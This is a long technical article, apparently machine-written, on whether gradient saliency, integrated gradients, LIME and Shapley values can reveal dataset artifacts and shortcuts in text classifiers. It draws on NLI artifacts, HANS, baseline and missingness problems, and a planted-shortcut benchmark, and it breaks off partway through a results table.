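# Can saliency, attention, LIME and influence functions expose dataset artifacts and nonlinear shortcuts?

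## What is a dataset artifact, and what would it mean for an explanation to expose one?

A supervised machine-learning model learns a task from labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the names of the animals they show, or film reviews marked positive or negative. Developers usually measure the model on a test set, a random part of the same collection that they kept back during training. If the collection contains an accidental regularity, such as snow behind most of the wolves or a copyright watermark on many of the horses, the test set contains it too, and a model that has learned little else can still score well. Researchers call such a regularity a dataset artifact. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from an artifact and that fails once the data change.

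Developers often look for shortcuts with local explanations, which each account for a single prediction. Gradient saliency, attention weights and LIME score the words or pixels of the input, while influence functions rank training examples by their effect on the prediction. Whether any of these methods can expose an artifact depends on what counts as an artifact and how much the developer already suspects.

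### Artifacts and shortcuts defined

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines dataset artifacts formally. Let f(x) be 1 if an input x has some property, such as containing the word "never", and 0 otherwise. Let y be the label, D the distribution of the training examples, and D* the distribution of the task that the developers want the model to learn. The property is a dataset artifact if f(x) and y correlate in D but not in D*.

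Normally, nobody can sample from D*. The closest substitute Pezeshkpour and colleagues offer is to imagine well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise labelling cases carefully drawn from the setting where the model will be used. Calling something an artifact therefore makes a claim about the intended task, and inspecting D alone cannot settle that claim.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned location rather than shape. At least three rules work on pictures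 with the original layout (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller), and telling them apart requires data with a systematically different make-up.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

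### Documented cases in text

The best-known dataset artifacts come from natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and labels a second sentence, the hypothesis, as an entailment (definitely true given the premise), a contradiction (definitely not true) or neutral (possibly true). For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (or MNLI), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

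Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 34% accuracy on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. The classifier reached 67% and about 53%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had evidently fallen into habits that revealed the label. They negated the premise to contradict it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" signal contradiction. They generalised to produce entailments ("animal" for "dog") and added a purpose or cause to produce neutral sentences. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their worked example contained both "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

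Such cues are common. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the same check with a newer pretrained network. The negation cue also fits the formal definition closely. According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

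A second artifact is the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of premise words, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it.

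They built a test set, HANS, to detect models that use the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it, so the rule gives the wrong answer. HANS covers three versions of the rule, in which the words of the second sentence appear anywhere in the first, as an unbroken run, or as a complete grammatical unit. Each version is tested with ten sentence templates, and the rule gives the right answer on half of them. Each template has 1,000 examples.

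Two of the models they tested, BERT and the LSTM, appear throughout this literature. BERT is a network that relates all the words in a text to one another through attention, which computes learned weighted averages. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in a huge body of text, and users then fine-tune it on their own tasks. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory. Learned gates control what enters and leaves that memory.

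BERT labelled 84% of the MNLI test set correctly. On the shared-words part of HANS, it was right in 95% of cases where entailment was the correct answer and in 16% where it was not. ESIM, an LSTM-based model, scored 98% and 1%. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but across the whole set they did about equally well on both kinds of case (75% and 77% correct), so difficulty alone does not explain the models' pattern of errors. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's errors on HANS almost disappeared. This suggests that the errors came more from the training data than from the architecture, although the added examples followed the same templates as the test.

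In a simpler case, some film reviews end with a score such as "3 out of 10". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) presents a program that searches for a small edit that reverses a classifier's prediction. For one warmly positive review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" was enough, even though the classifier had a test accuracy of 95.9%. A rating is good evidence of what the reviewer thought, so it counts as an artifact only if we assume, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues explicitly do, that the task is to infer sentiment from the prose.

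### How much counts as an artifact?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) goes much further and treats every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. Its reason is that negation or sarcasm can reverse the word's meaning, so a competent reader would not judge by that word alone.

They also model how artifacts arise. Suppose a word would occur equally often with two labels, but a writer discards each draft that pairs it with the less expected label with probability r. The more expected label then accompanies the word in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases: one half if r is 0, two thirds if r is one half, and all of them if r is 1. More data from the same writers will not bring the share back to one half. It only makes the excess easier to detect, with the statistic

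z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share among n occurrences of the word and p₀ the share that chance would give. On SNLI this test flagged a great many words, among them "for", "to" and "there".

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this combines two different kinds of correlation. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" normally leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. The correlation with "pizza" is the dangerous one, and telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues on which the label partly depends.

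Eisenstein's position seems stronger, at least for anyone reading explanations. In an inference example, we would expect a highlight on "not" both from a model that follows the negation shortcut and from one that reads the sentence properly. The highlight may therefore be accurate and still not show whether the model is using the shortcut.

### In the data, in the model, in the prediction

Pezeshkpour and colleagues distinguish three claims about an artifact, namely that it exists in a dataset, that a model generally uses it, and that the model used it for a particular prediction. An artifact can exist in a dataset without affecting a particular model, and a model that generally uses it may base a particular prediction on something else. Counting words in the training data can support only the first claim. The second requires altering the cue and observing how the model responds, and the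 third requires finding out what happened on that one input.

A cue can predict a label in a dataset without a model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface cues in MNLI and kept ten that passed statistical tests. A second program then removed each cue from examples without changing the relation between the sentences, and they measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues. RoBERTa, a similar network with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model used the cue that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. The rewriting often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of any single cue is an upper limit.

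Researchers only partly understand why a model relies on one cue rather than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In their experiments, networks sometimes relied more on the easier cue than on the more reliable one.

### What an explanation has to get right

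There are two main kinds of local explanation. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input by their importance to the prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over words or pixels. Instance attribution ranks training examples by their importance to the prediction.

Either kind of explanation is useful only so far as it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning, and distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose a classifier relies only on the "9/10" at the end of a review, and the explanation highlights "superb". Most readers would accept that explanation, even though it misrepresents the model's reasoning. Readers can also wrongly reject a faithful explanation of an artifact.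 A highlight on a stray punctuation mark looks like an error in the explanation, but the model may actually rely on that mark.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. A common workaround is to plant a shortcut in the training data, check that the model has learned it, and see whether the explanation reveals it. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it is wrong.

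### Confirming, discovering, clearing

People who use explanations to look for artifacts may be doing any of three tasks, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an engineer who receives a model that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the image.

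If she already suspects the tag, she can confirm her suspicion by picking X-rays that carry it and checking whether the explanation points to it. If she suspects nothing, she has to discover the artifact, perhaps from X-rays without any tag, and the explanations must look odd enough to make her suspicious. Her remaining task is to clear a model that doesn't use the tag, which requires that the explanation not point to the tag merely because it is in the image.

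Adebayo and colleagues used a separate measure for each job. They first trained pairs of models on images with and without a planted signal. They classed a model as reliant if adding the signal to a clean image switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then made the following comparisons.

| Job | What they compared | Good result |
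|---|---|---|
| Confirm a suspected artifact | The reliant model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that marks only the signal | Similar |
| Discover an unsuspected one | The two models' explanations of images without the signal | Different |
| Clear a model that uses none | The two models' explanations of images with the signal | Different |

A method can do well on the first row and badly on the other two. For example, a method that always highlighted the most striking object in a picture would always seem to confirm that the model used a bright tag, even when it didn't.

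### A shortcut made of two words

A negation word or a rating is a cue that can be identified on its own. Word overlap depends on two parts of the input, since "doctor" in the hypothesis counts as overlap only if it also appears in the premise. A nonlinear shortcut uses a combination of features as its cue, none of which needs to predict the label alone. In the simplest case, the label is 1 when exactly one of two words, A and B, is present.

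| Word A | Word B | Label | Example, with A = "not" and B = "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | very good |
| absent | present | 1 | very bad |
| present | absent | 1 | not good |
| present | present | 0 | not bad |

The phrases come from *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022), and 1 here means negative sentiment. A model can fit all four rows by learning how negation works or by memorising the word pairs. If it memorises the pairs, it will call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". Now suppose that, in some collection, two words A and B with no bearing on sentiment show the same pattern by accident. The property "contains exactly one of A and B" then predicts the label perfectly in D and not at all in D*, so it is an artifact by the formal definition.

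If the four rows are equally common, half the examples with A and half of those with B have label 1, so the single-word test of Gardner and colleagues gives z = 0 for both words and flags neither. No weighted sum of the two words with a cut-off can reproduce the labels either, because if each word alone lifts the total above the cut-off, both together lift it higher still, and the last row gets the wrong label. Balancing the data over pairs of words would remove the pattern, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that when the combination is what the model should learn, as with negation, this leaves nothing to learn.

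It is less clear how often trained models learn such combinations. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks tend to rely on cues with a linear relation to the label, which should make them less likely to learn a pure two-word pattern. But when a model does learn one, heatmaps are at a disadvantage in showing it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that reading a heatmap as faithful assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, and in the table the effect of adding A reverses when B is present.

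## How do gradient saliency and LIME score the features of an input?

Gradient methods and LIME both give each word in a text, such as a review, a score that can be shown on a heatmap. Gradient methods use calculus to calculate how the model's output would respond to small changes in the input. LIME hides parts of the input, runs the model again and gets the scores by fitting a simple formula to the results. LIME works with any model that returns an output, whereas gradient methods need access to the model's internals.

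Let f(x) be the model output to explain for an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ. For a classifier, f is often the logit, the raw score that the model computes for a class before converting it to a probability. With two classes, a logit of s becomes the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 1.5 means about 82%.

### The gradient

The plain gradient scores feature i by the partial derivative

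∂f/∂xᵢ,

the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Software first runs the model on the input, then works backwards from the output through each layer, applying the chain rule. One backward pass yields the derivatives for every feature, so the method is cheap. If a derivative is 2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. The score measures sensitivity to a small change, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the feature disappeared altogether.

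Gradient times input does try to estimate the effect of removal. Its score,

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

is the amount by which the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero and the derivative stayed the same all the way down. In a linear model the derivative does stay the same. In a deep network it usually doesn't.

### From a word's vector to one number

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The gradient for a token is therefore an equally long list. Scoring the token means reducing that list to one number, and there are several ways to do this.

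Suppose a word's embedding has only two numbers and its gradient is (3, −4). The L1 norm adds the absolute values and gives 7. The L2 norm, which is the vector's length, gives 5. The mean gives −0.5. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input for the whole word, also depends on the embedding. It is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 if the embedding is (2, 1), and 3 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −5 if the embedding is (1, 2).

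*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) shows that the L2 norm of the gradient is proportional to the largest shift in the output that a small change of fixed size to the embedding could cause. The L1 norm is proportional to the largest shift when the size limit on the change applies to each coordinate separately. Neither norm has a sign, so neither can separate evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. The mean has a sign, but positive and negative entries cancel, so a gradient of (4, −4) scores zero even though the model is very sensitive to that word. The mean also reflects the effect of raising every coordinate by the same amount, which has no special meaning in an embedding.

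Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found all of these reductions in earlier work, including the mean in the study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. In their example of a BERT classifier applied to a short film review, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm, the lowest by both gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier had tied actors' names to a label could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method. In their tests with planted shortcuts, the choice of reduction largely determined whether the gradient found the shortcut in BERT.

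The L2 score is still used on newer language models. Liu and colleagues applied it to the next-word model LLaMA-3.2 and traced its prediction that a person was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". They read this as a sign of possible political bias.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients because the plain gradient can be zero for a feature that clearly matters. Their method compares the input x with a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, such as a black image. The score of feature i is

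IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, software computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the feature's change from baseline to input. For text, it adds up these products over the coordinates of each token's embedding, so each token gets one signed number. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input is the crudest version of this calculation, with a baseline of zero and a single point, the input itself.

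The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate along the line gives the total change. Each score is therefore one feature's share of the difference between the output and the baseline output. Completeness can also be used to check the numerical approximation of the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

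They also found what looks like a dataset artifact. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they require, the method highlighted "how many" in questions with numerical answers, which makes sense, but it also highlighted "charles" as a trigger for yes-or-no questions.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a text of n words, LIME works as follows.

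1. Describe each altered copy of the text by a mask m = (m₁, …, mₙ), where mᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps word i and 0 if it hides it. For images, the parts are patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw many masks at random, picking first how many words to keep and then which ones. Run the model on each masked copy x_m and record f(x_m).
3. Give each copy a weight π(m) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text. This formula is the proximity kernel, and its width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as more words disappear.
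4. Fit a linear formula g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ by making the weighted error Σ π(m) × (f(x_m) − g(m))² as small as possible.

The score of word i is wᵢ, its slope in this fit, which estimates how much keeping the word adds to the output among the masked copies. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K words to have nonzero scores. They choose these words with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the formula using only those words.

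In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's top words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. First, some behaviour can't be explained by which parts of the input are present or absent. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", hiding patches won't reveal that the tint is responsible. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear formula that describes it well. Users can check how well the formula fits from its error on the masked copies, which is easy to report.

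### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, then

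φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

An input with n features has 2ⁿ sets of features, so for anything longer than a short sentence developers have to estimate Shapley values from samples. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it uses every mask, drops the limit on the number of words, and replaces the proximity kernel with a particular set of weights. Lundberg and Lee's software, SHAP, made this regression the standard way to compute Shapley values.

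### A model in which every method finds the rating

Consider a sentiment classifier whose logit for "positive" is

f = 2a + 0.5b − c,

where a, b and c are 1 if the review contains a high rating, the word "great" and the word "dull" respectively, and 0 if it doesn't. A review such as "Great cast, dull plot, 8/10" has a = b = c = 1 and a logit of 1.5.

The derivatives are 2, 0.5 and −1. Multiplying them by the inputs changes nothing, because all the inputs are 1. The derivatives are constant along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so integrated gradients from zero gives the same numbers. The outputs for LIME's masked copies fit a linear formula exactly, so with enough copies and no limit on the number of words, LIME recovers that formula with any kernel. Adding the rating raises the logit by 2 regardless of which features were added before it, so its Shapley value is 2. Likewise, the Shapley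 values are 0.5 for "great" and −1 for "dull".

All five methods return (2, 0.5, −1) and rank the rating highest. They agree because each feature has the same effect whatever else the review contains. The choice of method would hardly matter if real classifiers were built like this.

### A model with more evidence than it needs

Now suppose that a high rating (a) and the word "superb" (b) are each enough to convince the model, and that having both adds nothing:

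f = min(1, a + b), at a = b = 1.

Here a + b is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change to either feature has no effect. The gradient is zero for both, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients was meant to solve this problem, called saturation. It averages each derivative along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both features equal α and their sum is 2α. Each derivative is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. The average is 1/2, so each feature gets a score of 1/2, and the two scores add up to the full difference of 1. The Shapley values are the same, since whichever feature comes first gets all the credit and each comes first in half of the orders.

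LIME's scores depend on the kernel. The four possible copies have outputs 0 (both features hidden), 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the fitted slopes are 1/2 each. If the kernel instead gives a weight of 1 to the full text, 0.5 to each copy with one feature hidden, and 0.05 to the copy with both hidden, the slopes drop to 0.12. This happens because the only copy with a different output has little weight. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general objection that LIME is not guaranteed to sample beyond the flat part of the function.

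| Method | Literal meaning of a score | Score of each feature in the saturated model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output for a very small change in the feature | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Change in output from zero to the feature's value, if the gradient were constant | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference in output between the input and a baseline | 1/2 |
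| LIME | Slope of a linear formula fitted to masked copies | 1/2 with equal weights, less with a narrow kernel |
| Shapley value | Average change in output when the feature arrives, over all orders | 1/2 |

Saturation can hide shortcuts. A model may have learned a shortcut so well that the cue is more than enough to determine the prediction, so the gradient on a rating can be near zero even when the model relies on it heavily. Hiding one word at a time fails in the same way, because either the rating or "superb" is enough to keep the output at 1 when the other is hidden.

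### The baseline

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both need a definition of an absent feature, and the choice can change the result. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. They consider both results correct, but for different questions.

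The choice of baseline affects even the additive classifier's scores. A common baseline for Shapley values is the average of a reference set of inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and that average. Suppose 80% of the reference reviews carry a high rating, while 10% contain "great" and 10% "dull". The rating now scores 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, "great" scores 0.45 and "dull" scores −0.9. The model hasn't changed, but the rating, which has the largest coefficient, now has the score smallest in magnitude because its average is already close to 1. An artifact that occurs throughout a dataset is especially likely to get a low score for this reason.

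Something similar happens with images. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so if the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero. A black border or pen mark could then drive the prediction without showing up in the heatmap.

Researchers haven't agreed on a baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they conceded that it isn't a valid input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that handle both pictures and text, replaces the user's words with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token instead. That paper's diffusion language model learns by restoring masked tokens, so it has learned to treat the mask as "no information at this position". Autoregressive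 models, which predict each token from the ones before it and include most large language models, have no such token, and according to the same paper they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information either.

If that is right, integrated gradients has no fully sound baseline for most current language models. It may still be useful in practice, since *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested on language models and vision-language models.

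### Masking, samples and the choice of output

LIME users must also choose how to hide a word. They can delete it, or replace it with a mask token or the token that stands for unknown words. Deletion adds no foreign symbol, but it can produce fluent text with a different meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good". Bastings and colleagues point out that BERT learns the mask token in its original training but doesn't see it during fine-tuning, and in their tests the unknown-word token mostly gave LIME better results. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and describes this as free of the distortions that zero or average values bring, which seems optimistic as a general rule.

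The number of samples matters because LIME tests only a fraction of the possible masks. A 20-word sentence has about a million masks, so 1,000 samples cover about 0.1% of them. A second run will draw different samples, whereas computing the gradient involves no random sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that sampling and other sources of uncertainty in LIME's fit are easy to overlook. Running LIME twice with different random seeds is an easy way to check how much the ranking changes.

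Finally, the user must choose whether to explain the logit or the probability. In a two-class model that predicts a probability p, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is the same for every word, so it shrinks all the scores without changing their order. At a logit of 6 it is about 0.0025, so the heatmap may look blank unless the software rescales the colours.

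For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path, so it weights early and late parts differently, which can reorder the words in a nonlinear model. Shapley values and LIME scores can change too. In the additive classifier, the Shapley values for the probability are about 0.40, 0.09 and −0.18, which are no longer in the exact ratio of the coefficients, and LIME's linear formula no longer fits perfectly. The difference is larger with more than two classes, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others.

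### Missingness bias

Masking words can distort a classifier's output beyond the intended removal of information. If the classifier was trained only on complete reviews, its training didn't determine how it should respond when half the words are replaced by a placeholder, so its output may reflect the placeholders more than the remaining words. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since a point halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding of "great" generally doesn't correspond to any word.

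Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem and measured it in images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares in photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans images with small sliding filters. Its predictions shifted towards classes that resemble the pattern of black squares, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the original subject.

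When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME's explanations with eight different mask colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than randomly selected regions would. They also ran a common test of explanations, removing the top-ranked regions to see how soon the prediction changed, and random rankings did about as well as LIME's.

Results were much better with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them through attention. It can leave patches out instead of masking them, so no mask affects its output. Retraining ResNet-50 on partly masked images also reduced the bias, but the explanations then describe the retrained model rather than the original.

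Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that the problem persists. In one of their examples, a vision transformer correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still in plain view. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs, q(c), with how often it does so on complete ones, p(c):

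bias = Σ q(c) × ln(q(c)/p(c)).

The result is zero if the shares are identical. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones, the result is about 0.19. The measure compares only these overall shares, so a model could get many masked scans wrong and still score zero if its errors in each direction cancelled out.

The proposed remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits. If z is the vector of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. It chooses W and b so that the adjusted predictions on masked inputs match the model's original predictions on the complete inputs as closely as possible. This is an easy optimisation problem because every local optimum is a global one.

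Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for images, Llama-3.1-8B for exam questions, and boosted decision trees for tables of patient data. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. After MCal adjusted the outputs for those scans, LIME and SHAP also chose regions that better preserved the prediction on their own. The method needs the model's logits, which some commercial services don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

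MCal's training target also makes it harder to look for shortcuts, because it treats every change in prediction under masking as an error. This includes changes that should occur because the mask covers something the model relies on, such as a tumour or a hospital tag.

The correction may also change a heatmap less than expected from the bias figures. In a two-class model with a single logit, it multiplies that logit by one constant and adds another. Fitting LIME to the corrected logit therefore multiplies every slope by the first constant, and the words keep their order if that constant is positive. The order can change if the user fits LIME to the probability instead, if the model has several logits, or if the user fits a separate correction for each proportion of hidden features, as Sridhar and colleagues recommend.

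## Do saliency and LIME find a shortcut that was planted in a text classifier?

Feature attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. To find out which rankings to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data in a study released in 2021, so they knew in advance which words an explanation should rank highest.

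### The protocol

The test has six steps.

1. Choose a type of shortcut and the tokens that will carry it.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and label each copy by the shortcut's rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data. Also build a test set in which every example carries the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data.
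4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut and that the second can't.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the tokens of every synthetic test example by their contribution to the prediction.
6. Measure how close the planted tokens come to the top of the ranking.

The planted tokens were nonsense words that didn't occur in the original data, so no existing example could contradict the rule. The mixed datasets were 20% larger than the originals.

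Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token decides the label, so one nonsense word means label 0 and another means label 1. This imitates cues such as "never" in natural language inference. In the second, token in context, the same two words decide the label only if a third special word also appears in the text. In the third, the ordered pair, both words must appear, and whichever comes first decides the label. For example, the review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is plainly favourable but gets label 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. Without "onea" it would keep its original positive label.

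The planted shortcuts included context and order because real cues often depend on both. For example, "3" in a film review indicates a bad rating when "out of 10" follows it, but not by itself.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, to encourage a model to learn the combination. In a balanced dataset, each token of an ordered pair is then about equally common under both labels.

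They planted each shortcut in three English datasets with two labels each. SST2 has short passages from film reviews, about 20 tokens long. IMDB has whole film reviews, about ten times as long. Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. For each of the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, they trained a BERT model with about 110 million parameters and an LSTM with about 5 million.

### Did the models really use the shortcuts?

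The models trained on mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of the synthetic test examples correctly, while the models trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. The rest of the text therefore didn't help predict these labels, so the models trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens.

On the original test sets, planting a shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at ordinary test results would have had almost no warning of it.

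These checks don't fully establish that the model learned the token-in-context shortcut. Every synthetic test example contains the context word, so a model that relied only on the other word would also score 100%. This is less likely because such a model would make mistakes on the lone tokens in the training data, but the published accuracies don't rule it out. If the model did work this way, a method that highlighted only that word would be correct.

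### Two measures

The first measure is precision@k, where k is the number of planted tokens (one for the single-token shortcut and two for the others). It is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the top k tokens of the ranking, averaged over the test set D:

p@k = (1/|D|) × Σ |top k tokens of x ∩ planted tokens of x| / k.

The second metric, mean rank, is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to reach all the planted tokens. The best value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other ninth, its precision on that example is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A random ranking never scored above 0.1 in precision.

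A method with slightly better precision can have a much worse mean rank. On the LSTM with an ordered pair in the Toxicity data, the L2 norm of the gradient had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13, while the mean of the gradient had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21. When the mean of the gradient missed a token, it placed that token much further down its ranking.

### Results for BERT and the LSTM

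The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. All gradient methods here explain the logit. Integrated gradients uses 100 points on the path, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 samples and hides words by replacing them with the unknown-word token.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
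|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
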